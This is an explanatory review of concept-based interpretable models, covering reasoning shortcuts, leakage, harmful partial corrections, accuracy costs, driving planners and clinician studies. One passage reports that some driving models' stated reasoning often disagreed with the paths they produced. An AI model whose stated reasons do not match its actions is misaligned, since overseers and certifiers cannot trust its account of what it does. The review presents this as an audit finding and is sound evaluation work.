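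Researchers study the problem on BDD-OIA, a set of frames from driving videos. According to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), it has about 16,000 training frames, labelled with 21 concepts and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right). The experiments use the same traffic rules that Marconato and colleagues used in 2023. For a left turn, for example, some concepts are reasons the car can turn and others are reasons it can't, such as an obstacle or a solid line. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lists confusing pedestrians with red lights as a common shortcut on these data, since both lead to the correct action in every training example.

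The labels in BDD-OIA make an audit harder. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) points out that annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason the car stopped. If people are crossing in front of a car that is waiting at a red light, the label for "pedestrian" is 0. A model that detected every pedestrian would therefore score lower on concept accuracy than one that detected only the pedestrians who made the car stop. Several concepts also have very few examples.

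The 2024 benchmark suite avoids these problems by rendering artificial traffic scenes. Its software picks an action, then a set of concepts that leads to it, and then draws the scene. A researcher can leave certain combinations out of the training data and use them for testing, or switch to the ambulance rule and check whether the outputs are still right.

Before training, a developer can look for possible shortcuts by checking which concepts could be swapped without changing the output in any training example. Those concepts most need their own labels. The developer can also add training tasks with different rules, such as the ambulance rule, so that swapping the concepts leads to wrong outputs. Both fixes require more labelling. Radiologists could do the same check on a list of findings, since two findings that always lead to the same diagnosis could also be swapped.

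### Whether a concept responds to the right part of the image

A model can predict a concept correctly and still rely on irrelevant evidence. Sinha and Zhang describe two tests of this. In one, researchers drew heat maps for individual concepts and found that the concept predictors also responded to the background. In the other, researchers covered the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still predicted it.

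Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of this kind in October 2026, in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Researchers most often test concept models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. An annotator labelled each photograph separately, but most developers use a version in which every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, chosen by majority vote.

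The two sets of labels agree in only about 82% of cases, partly because a bird's legs or tail are often out of view. Yet concept models match the species labels about 95% of the time, which would be very hard without inferring hidden features from the species. Very high concept accuracy is therefore a warning sign in this case.

The auditors then tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the concepts alone. They gave several classifiers the annotators' labels for each photograph, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Concept models commonly exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because each photograph had only one annotator and a yes-or-no label omits details such as the exact shade of a wing, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

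In concept embedding models, some information reaches the output without passing through the displayed concept scores. These models represent each concept internally as a list of numbers but display only a single score for it. The auditors trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the species from the displayed scores and compared its accuracy with the model's own.

| Model and labels | Model's accuracy | Probe on displayed scores |
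|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, one label set per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding, separate labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, one label set per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, separate labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |

An ordinary concept bottleneck model computes its output only from its concept scores, so its 3.6-point gap with species labels probably reflects differences in how the auditors and the developers trained the last step. The embedding model's 15.3-point gap is much harder to explain that way.

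A larger part of the extra accuracy comes from the scores themselves. The auditors built models whose concept predictor processed only a small patch of the photograph at a time, and again used a probe to measure how much the scores revealed about the species. The probe was 72% accurate with a standard network that covers the whole bird, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90% and 76%, because small patches can't show a whole shape or pattern. For the 33-pixel model, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Changing the network alters more than its field of view, so these figures show only roughly how much of the accuracy comes from each source.

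Small patches also let the auditors trace each score to an exact place in the photograph. With the species labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the wings and tail, since the head identifies the species and the species determines all the labels. When the auditors trained the model on the separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. This partly fixed the problem, although tail and leg concepts still did badly.

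For models that see the whole image, the auditors blurred the part of the bird named in a concept and compared the effect with blurring a random area. In the concept embedding model, blurring the named part lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than a random blur did, but blurring that part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

The German traffic-sign classifier also learned from one list of labels per sign type. An engineer could run the same test on it by blurring the construction-site symbol on roadwork signs and checking whether the model stops reporting the symbol.

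The test needs some judgement. Blurring produces unfamiliar images, so the auditors also blurred other areas for comparison. Some concepts have no single location. "Approaching stopped vehicle", for example, depends on how two vehicles are moving. Doctors also legitimately infer some findings from the surrounding tissue.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Saralajew and colleagues do not consider all of this extra accuracy a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues for leakage on the grounds that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage discards useful evidence that nobody has named. The position paper accepts that some leakage is harmful, but argues that a model can keep the rest without losing accurate concepts or useful corrections.

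Its main example uses only 22 of the bird concepts. A model trained to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. Another model, which had 500 additional internal units with no assigned meaning, identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost exactly as accurate. Its output also improved more when its concepts were corrected, because its training included an extra penalty for output errors that remain after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values.

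The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five most important concepts in the leak-free model were also among the five internal values with the largest weights in the model with extra units. Two copies of the leak-free model with different random starting values shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is a strong argument against choosing the leak-free model automatically. A hospital that rejected the other model would lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for an explanation that was incomplete anyway. The argument is weaker if the extra information might reflect a hospital's scanner rather than a real but unnamed sign of disease. The position paper treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer that objection. An auditor of a medical device has to answer it, but can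 learn little about what the other 500 units contribute from agreement on the five largest weights.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The additional units must contain all the useful information that the concepts lack, and information about a named concept must stay in the value that a person would correct. They proved that these conditions do not guarantee helpful corrections by constructing cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first as nearly as one likes, yet correcting the concept makes the error arbitrarily large. This happens because the label predictor has learned to combine the model's mistaken concept values with the additional units, and a correction changes only the concept values.

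In his position paper, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the reply, had already conceded that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and the main open question is how to train a model so that corrections help.

### How a true correction can make the output worse

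Corrections can do harm even without leakage. The toy driving model from the beginning computes the score 0.2 + 0.7 × (stopped vehicle) + 0.4 × (pedestrian) − 0.3 × (free lane). It brakes if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped lorry and has no free lane beside it, but the concept predictor mistakes the lorry for a pedestrian.

| Concepts corrected | Stopped vehicle | Pedestrian | Score | Decision |
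|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Brake |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Drive on |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Brake |

The two errors cancel out. If a person notices only that there is no pedestrian and corrects that error, the car no longer brakes for the lorry. In practice, most corrections are probably partial like this, because few people will check every concept on a long list.

The extra penalty in the defence of leakage covers only the last row, in which every concept is right. To test what happens when only some concepts have been corrected, Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With that penalty, correcting the whole list slightly improved the average prediction. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Less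 complete lists tended to have more of these harmful orders.

They then added a second penalty for any single correction that increases the loss, which reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and hardly changed accuracy. The share is still high partly because it counts even tiny increases. The largest increase in log loss averaged only 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both.

### Less harm, but also less help

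In November 2026, Lai and colleagues asked whether training methods that reduce harm really make corrections better. They separate two quantities. Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that make a prediction worse, and useful gain is the average decrease from those that improve it:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Suppose corrections to one model cause a harm of 0.10 and a useful gain of 0.30, reducing its loss by 0.20. A second model that responds half as strongly might have a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.15. Its harm is lower, but corrections reduce its loss by only 0.10. A model that did not respond to the radiologist's corrections at all would have no harm. Poor initial predictions can also make harm look low, because they leave less room for a correction to make them worse.

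The researchers compared two training methods on three collections of breast ultrasound images. One minimises the average loss over the possible partial corrections, and the other minimises the loss for the worst of them. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both models the same uncorrected predictions. The worst-case method caused less harm in all 21 comparisons but always lost more useful gain than it removed harm. These are the results when the training and test images came from the same collection:

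| Collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private hospital collection | 0.0081 | 0.0173 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 |

A developer who chose the model with less harm would therefore have chosen the less helpful one. When the researchers chose this way and corrected two findings per case, the corrections fixed fewer wrong predictions, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

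Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with the penalty on harmful single corrections. The penalty reduced harm for all 80 concept lists, as Verghese and colleagues had found, but it also increased the loss for all 80. Most of that increase was present before any concept was corrected. When Lai and colleagues held the uncorrected predictions fixed, the penalised model kept only 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain from single corrections. In these experiments, the penalty seems mostly to have made the model respond less to corrections. They got a similar reduction in harm, with a lower loss, by shrinking an unpenalised model's response to every correction.

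The 21 ultrasound comparisons share images and models, so they are not independent confirmations. On a separate set of 146 cases, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The worst-case method's disadvantage also appeared only where the models predicted the findings poorly. In one BUS-BRA comparison, the ranking of the two methods reversed when the researchers started from the other model's uncorrected predictions. The audit method is easier to defend than any general ranking of the two training methods. A developer who reports lower harm should also report the useful gain and the loss before and after correction.

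The benefit also depends on which concepts the person gets right. In the robot experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A hospital should therefore measure its readers' accuracy on the findings they will correct most often.

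A plausible rule can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. When the researchers prevented the "knees" concept from counting against a robot type, the model became more accurate before corrections, because it stopped relying on a concept it could not detect. A developer who compared only the uncorrected models would therefore have kept the rule. But with the rule, correcting every concept improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without it.

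### A checklist for auditors

Rountree and colleagues applied the last test in this list to the design of the Concept-Wrapper Network. Each result holds only for data like the test data, so an auditor should repeat the tests for other hospitals, cameras or types of road.

| Test | Reassuring result | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare concepts with labels for each image, including scenes where only one of two similar concepts is present | The model tells them apart | Swapped concepts in those scenes | The model may use the wrong evidence |
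| Apply a new rule to the same concepts, as with the ambulance | Outputs are still right | Shortcuts that matter under the new rule | Shortcuts that matter only under other rules |
| Predict the output from the true concepts, with and without the model's values | The values add almost nothing | Substantial leakage | Swapped concepts |
| Round the model's own concept values | Accuracy stays the same | Dependence on the exact values | The pattern of 0s and 1s may still identify the hospital or species |
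| Retrain with an absurd concept list | Accuracy falls sharply | A design that works equally well with any list | Leakage through the real list |
| Predict the output from the displayed concept values alone | Accuracy matches the model's | A large contribution from hidden values | Leakage within the displayed values |
| Blur the named part, then other parts | The concept responds mainly to the named part | A concept that ignores its own evidence | The concept may also use other clues |
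| Correct one, several and all concepts, and record harm, useful gain and loss | Loss falls at each stage and ends lower than the rival model's | Low harm that comes only from a weak response or a poor start | Real users may make different corrections |
| Swap concept values between two situations that differ in known concepts | Only the concepts that differ change the output | Large effects from concepts that should not matter | The concepts themselves may be inaccurate |

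## Measuring what transparency costs

A concept model can pass all of these tests and still be a bad choice if it makes more errors than a black box, costs too much to build or reacts too slowly. Researchers disagree most about the errors, partly because many of their comparisons are between models that differ in more than interpretability.

### How to compare fairly

To measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, a developer should train a readable model and a black box on the same data, tune both with equal effort, and test them on the same new cases. Both should use the same backbone, the pretrained network that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model. In the traffic-sign comparison, which used one architecture for both, the concept model made almost three times as many errors as the black box.

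The developer should also test for leakage, because a concept model that matches a black box only through leakage has lost some of its transparency.

Rudin thinks a comparison on a fixed data set can be unfair to readable models, because people who understand a model can use it to improve the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. By interpreting the results, the team found problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the team's most accurate models were simple and readable. A developer could therefore measure the gap twice, first on the original data and again after spending equal time improving the data for each model.

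### The data behind Rudin's claim

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, which means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

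Not every readable model does this well. In the 1990s pneumonia project, which also used structured data, logistic regression was clearly less accurate than the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues later used a more accurate readable method. A large accuracy gap may therefore come from the particular readable method a developer tried.

A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing, so a model has to construct meaningful features first. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images, and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, adds that the definition of interpretability changes for raw data, where people may need visual explanations. A model might then count as interpretable if it matched part of an X-ray to a similar part of an earlier one, even without giving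 a radiologist a list of findings to correct. A concept bottleneck model has to provide that list, which is a stricter requirement, so evidence that it loses accuracy does not refute Rudin's claim.

Some concept models are no less accurate than ordinary networks. The eye-scan system had the same error rate with its tissue map as a network without one, and the knee model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. In both cases, the intermediate step probably contained nearly all the information the decision depended on.

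### Concepts taken from a trained black box

The choice of concepts can cause part of the loss, because people and language models often list concepts that don't help with the task or that the images don't show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore took their concepts from a black box that had already learned the task. The researchers, from the Politecnico di Milano and MIT, worked in four steps:

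1. They trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the black box's internal values into features, and removed features that were almost never active.
2. For each remaining feature, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it and ten that did not, and asked for a short name.
3. They had GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, because a name is only a guess at what the feature responds to.
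4. They trained a concept predictor on these labels, then a linear label predictor with a penalty that kept most of its weights at zero.

| Test | Black box | Concept model, about 5 concepts per decision | Concept model, average over limits from 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, accuracy | 76.67% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| Skin lesions, accuracy | 79.37% | 72.75% | 75.51% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.37% | 70.14% | 71.54% |
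| Everyday objects, accuracy | 76.15% | 72.18% | 73.64% |

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the seven types of lesion. With about five concepts per decision, the new concept model made 13% more errors than the black box on birds and 32% more on skin lesions. The best rival concept model was 69.12% accurate on birds and 64.55% on skin lesions, so the new model closed more than half of the gap between that rival and the black box on both. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis acknowledges that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours".

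A hospital would also get less transparency than the concept names suggest. The researchers had no dermatologists' labels to check the skin concepts against. Even measured against GPT-4.1's labels, the concept predictions had an average AUC of 0.81, and 0.67 for the worst tenth.

### Why the size of the gap varies

The gap depends on how many concepts the model may use. On average, about five concepts account for at least 95% of a decision, though MIT News describes this as a limit of five per prediction. A stricter limit shortens explanations and reduces leakage, but also lowers accuracy.

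De Santis and colleagues checked for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. On the bird photographs, an earlier design came close to the black box's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision, but it did just as well with random words. Its developers had assigned each concept to certain species and looked for it only in photographs of those species, so detecting a concept was nearly the same as detecting a species. As a result, transparency seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly. When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in all the photographs, accuracy fell substantially.

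Their own model did better with real concepts than with random words at three to five concepts per decision, but about the same at ten or more. The averages in the table's last column therefore probably include some leakage, and the five-concept results are a better estimate of the performance lost to transparency. Even those results may understate the loss, because models with random words still did much better than chance.

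The backbone matters too. Tapli and colleagues combined four backbones with four vision-language models, which scored how well each concept matched each image, and tested the combinations on 100 kinds of object.

| Backbone | Classifier without concepts | Concept models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.30% | 85.56% to 90.12% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 89.28% to 92.22% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 88.40% to 93.68% |
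| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% to 96.14% |

With ResNet, adding concepts lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the vision-language model. Yet every concept model with the Perception Encoder was more accurate than the ResNet classifier without concepts. A developer who added concepts and upgraded the backbone at the same time could wrongly conclude that the concepts had improved accuracy.

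Tapli and colleagues also trained their concept models to imitate the outputs of the classifier that did not use concepts. In one ResNet experiment, this raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy. They acknowledge that these models still need checking for leakage.

### Letting information bypass the concepts

Developers can recover accuracy with a side channel, which passes extra information from the image to the label predictor without going through the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on it. They run the model normally, then run it again with the side channel's values replaced by ones that do not depend on the image:

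independence score = cases with the same prediction both times / all cases

If the score is 60%, disabling the side channel changes 40% of the predictions. For a test on 1,000 cases, the formula Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, although their own example gives 2.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything the task required. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the two sets of predictions. In a model that judged whether a celebrity in a photograph was young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and concepts such as grey hair replaced unnamed values among the largest weights. By varying the strength of the penalty, a developer could show a hospital how much accuracy a model would lose at each level of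 reliance on the concepts.

Removing the model's dependence on the side channel reduced accuracy much more when the task was to add two handwritten digits. Models with a linear label predictor were accurate only when they depended completely on the side channel, and were very inaccurate without it. The list of concepts was complete because it identified both digits, but the label predictor was too simple to combine them. A medical model could have the same problem if a diagnosis applied only when exactly one of two findings was present, because a linear score cannot express that rule. The developer could use a more flexible label predictor, which would be harder to interpret, instead of adding findings to a list that was already complete.

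### Measured comparisons in driving

Complete driving systems differ in their sensors, training data and size, so comparing two companies' cars would reveal little about how readable steps affect driving. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) changed only the planner in a single system, UniAD. This end-to-end model from 2023 also outputs detected objects, forecasts of their movements and a map of the drivable area. Look kept these outputs and replaced the learned planner, in turn, with sixteen textbook planners, whose hand-written rules an engineer can read.

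The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine progress along the route with safety and comfort. UniAD's planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. That textbook planner finds a way around stationary obstacles, then optimises steering and speed over the next three seconds, checking at each step for collisions with the forecast positions of moving cars.

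| What the added car does | UniAD's learned planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Approaches from ahead | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crosses | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Drives in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steers towards the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| No added car | 59.3 | 67.4 |

The textbook planner gained nothing against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn.

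The readable outputs also let researchers locate some faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception output, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie in either perception or planning.

This is good evidence that a readable planner need not drive worse than a learned one, but the 9.8-point margin probably overstates its advantage. The sixteen textbook planners averaged only 33.5, and seven scored below UniAD. Look chose the best one by its score on this same test, although a similar planner scored 41.0 and none had been tuned on HUGSIM. HUGSIM also does not penalise using the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which does, the planner that Look chose scored 81.6, while a simpler one that followed the mapped route scored 90.0. A newer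 learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenarios.

A different test can reverse a result. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes paths for a recorded drive but never controls the car. On the nuScenes recordings, one textbook planner stayed closer to the human driver's path than UniAD's planner, with an average error of 0.735 metres against 0.947. It had fewer collisions by one count (0.14% against 0.53%) but more by another (0.75% against 0.28%). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* concludes that closeness to a recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving.

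*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports a larger gap. In the CARLA simulator, three planners scored between 72.0 and 75.1, while the best model that had to use sensors scored 53.6. The simulator gave the three planners exact information about the scene, which no real car has. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of perception more than the merits of modular design.

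Designing a network for detailed perception, for example to produce better object lists, may also indirectly worsen its driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) finds that high-resolution features in a view from above help with perception tasks but make the planner overfit, meaning that it learns details of the training drives that do not carry over to new ones.

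### Companies' reasons for their designs

Companies mostly defend their designs with arguments that also help sell those designs. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argues that separate modules make a system cumbersome and limited, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the driving-software company Wayve, argues in a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that one large model spreads the cost over many customers' applications.

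Waymo partly agrees, saying in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its many specialised modules became impossible to maintain at scale, so it moved to fewer, larger models. It still rejects a single black box, and a separate system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also uses human-readable outputs describing objects and road layouts to run simulations efficiently and give feedback during training. If it needs these outputs anyway, showing them to an auditor may add little cost.

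Waymo also reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This result is measured, but it does not show whether the same cars would drive better or worse without readable outputs. Axios gives no comparative figures to support the Waymo vice president's statement that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard.

NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* promotes its Alpamayo models to companies that need interpretable outputs for safety certification, because the models show their reasoning alongside the path. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, the models' paths often disagreed with their stated directions, so a manufacturer should check that the two match before using the stated reasoning as safety evidence.

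### Labels, updates, delay and trade secrets

Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take much more expert work, but gives no figure in hours. As a rough estimate from the knee data, a radiologist who needed 5 seconds to label each of the ten findings in 36,369 X-rays would take about 505 hours, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work. A second reader would double the hours. De Santis and colleagues spent about $0.16 per concept using GPT-4.1 to name and label concepts, or roughly $12 for all 73 skin concepts, but a hospital would still have to pay experts to check the labels.

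Changing the list later takes more work. Labeling an eleventh knee finding would take another 50 hours, and the developer would then have to retrain both halves of the model and repeat the tests. If the concepts were taken from a black box, retraining it could produce a different list, making it hard for an auditor to compare the new version with the old one. Updates that don't change the list can be easier than updates to a black box. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* notes that engineers can replace the algorithm in one module without extensive changes to the others.

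Delay also matters in a car, which travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second at 100 km/h. A small concept layer should add very little computation, but generating sentences takes longer. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so it uses them for slower reasoning about unusual scenes and leaves immediate reactions to a faster part of the system. Its research model EMMA also needed a lot of computing power, according to Understanding AI. A modular system has overhead too, because it runs several models and passes intermediate representations between them.

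Readable models can also expose trade secrets. Rudin points out that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, but then customers would have less reason to pay for each prediction. A company can limit this risk by showing a readable model to regulators and hospitals in confidence. Even if a competitor learned the list of findings and their weights, it would still need the labelled images to build the concept predictor.

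Rudin has proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. These reports would give hospitals some of the figures they need to weigh the benefits of an interpretable model against its drawbacks.

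### How many errors reviewers would have to catch

Suppose a clinic examines 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have melanoma. A black box has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of the melanomas, and so misses 20. A concept model is less sensitive, but reviewers can inspect its concepts and correct some of its errors. If s_B and s_C are the two sensitivities and p is the share of patients with the disease, then:

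extra missed cases = 10,000 × p × (s_B − s_C)

share of missed cases that reviewers must catch = (s_B − s_C) / (1 − s_C)

| Loss of sensitivity | Cases the concept model misses | Extra missed cases | Share reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| 2 percentage points | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| 5 percentage points | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 percentage points | 40 | 20 | 50% |

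A loss of 5 points is realistic, since the balanced accuracy of De Santis and colleagues' skin model fell by 5.2 points, although that figure covers all seven types of lesion, not just melanoma. With that loss, reviewers would have to catch 10 of the 30 missed melanomas without knowing which negative results were wrong. If the model correctly clears 80% of the healthy patients, it gives 7,870 negative results, so reviewers who checked them all would find one of those 10 melanomas for every 787 results.

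De Santis and colleagues give an example of an error that a reviewer could catch. Their model reported "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not in the image and wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. But if every listed concept is correct and the list omits something important, the reviewer has nothing to correct. Reviewers also make mistakes, and doctors who use a black box can catch some of its errors by looking at the skin themselves. The following table uses invented numbers to show how these complications change the target.

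| Assumption | Missed cases reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| No complications | 10 of 30 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn 5 correct detections | 15 of 30 |
| Doctors using the black box catch 4 of its 20 missed cases | 14 of 30 |
| 12 of the missed cases involve no wrong concept | 10 of 18 |
| All three complications together | 19 of 18, which is impossible |

The clinic should also count false alarms, because each percentage-point drop in specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears) gives 98 more healthy patients a positive result.

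Nobody can correct a car's concepts in time to prevent a crash, so a readable driving system has to make up for any loss in safety through later repairs. If a fleet would have 100 collisions with a black-box planner and 110 over the same distance with a readable one, engineers would have to use the readable planner's logs to prevent 10 more collisions than they could by retraining the black box. The extra collisions before the repair would still have happened. There is no such loss if the readable planner collides less often from the start, as all of Look's readable planners did per step driven in simulation.

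## Checking whether drivers and clinicians decide better

Reviewers can correct a readable model's extra errors only if they notice them. Even when an explanation is faithful, people may ignore it or find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with reasons. So researchers have to show people the explanation and check what they decide.

### Why trust is the wrong measure

Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Suppose an AI system classifies 100 moles as melanoma or harmless and is right about 80 of them. A doctor sees its answer and makes the final diagnosis. There are only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong one gets the diagnosis right. These numbers are invented:

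| What the doctor sees | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |
| Output and a persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Output and an informative explanation | 74 | 6 | 80 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanation, the doctor agrees with the AI much more often and would probably report trusting it more, but is no more accurate. With the informative explanation, the doctor agrees less often and makes eight fewer mistakes. A study therefore has to include cases where the AI is wrong and report their results separately from those where it is right.

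Some studies can't show whether explanations help people make better decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a test that used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy.

Trust ratings also depend on past experience. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, trust in an automated system tends to fall quickly after an error and often does not fully recover, even if the system then performs steadily. A low rating may therefore reflect an earlier error more than the current advice.

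### Deliberately biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested over-reliance directly. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

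They assessed two patients without AI and six with its predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
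|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps seemed to recover about 2 points of the loss from biased advice, but this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is also possible.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour says this is because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

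A wrong concept might be easier to reject than a misleading heat map. A doctor who reads "low bone density" as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis would probably notice that it makes no sense. But if the model's list of concepts contained only lung findings, information about age could leak into the value for "opacity", and the doctor would see a medically sensible reason for a wrong diagnosis. The experiment tested only heat maps, so it can't show which would happen more often.

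### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested an explanation much closer to a list of concepts. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified images with established signs, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. The model learned to detect these signs, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the signs it finds and outlines them on the image. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, against 80% for an ordinary network.

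In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation too.

| Measure | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

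The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation could be due to chance. The explanation did raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, so measuring only trust would have made it look successful.

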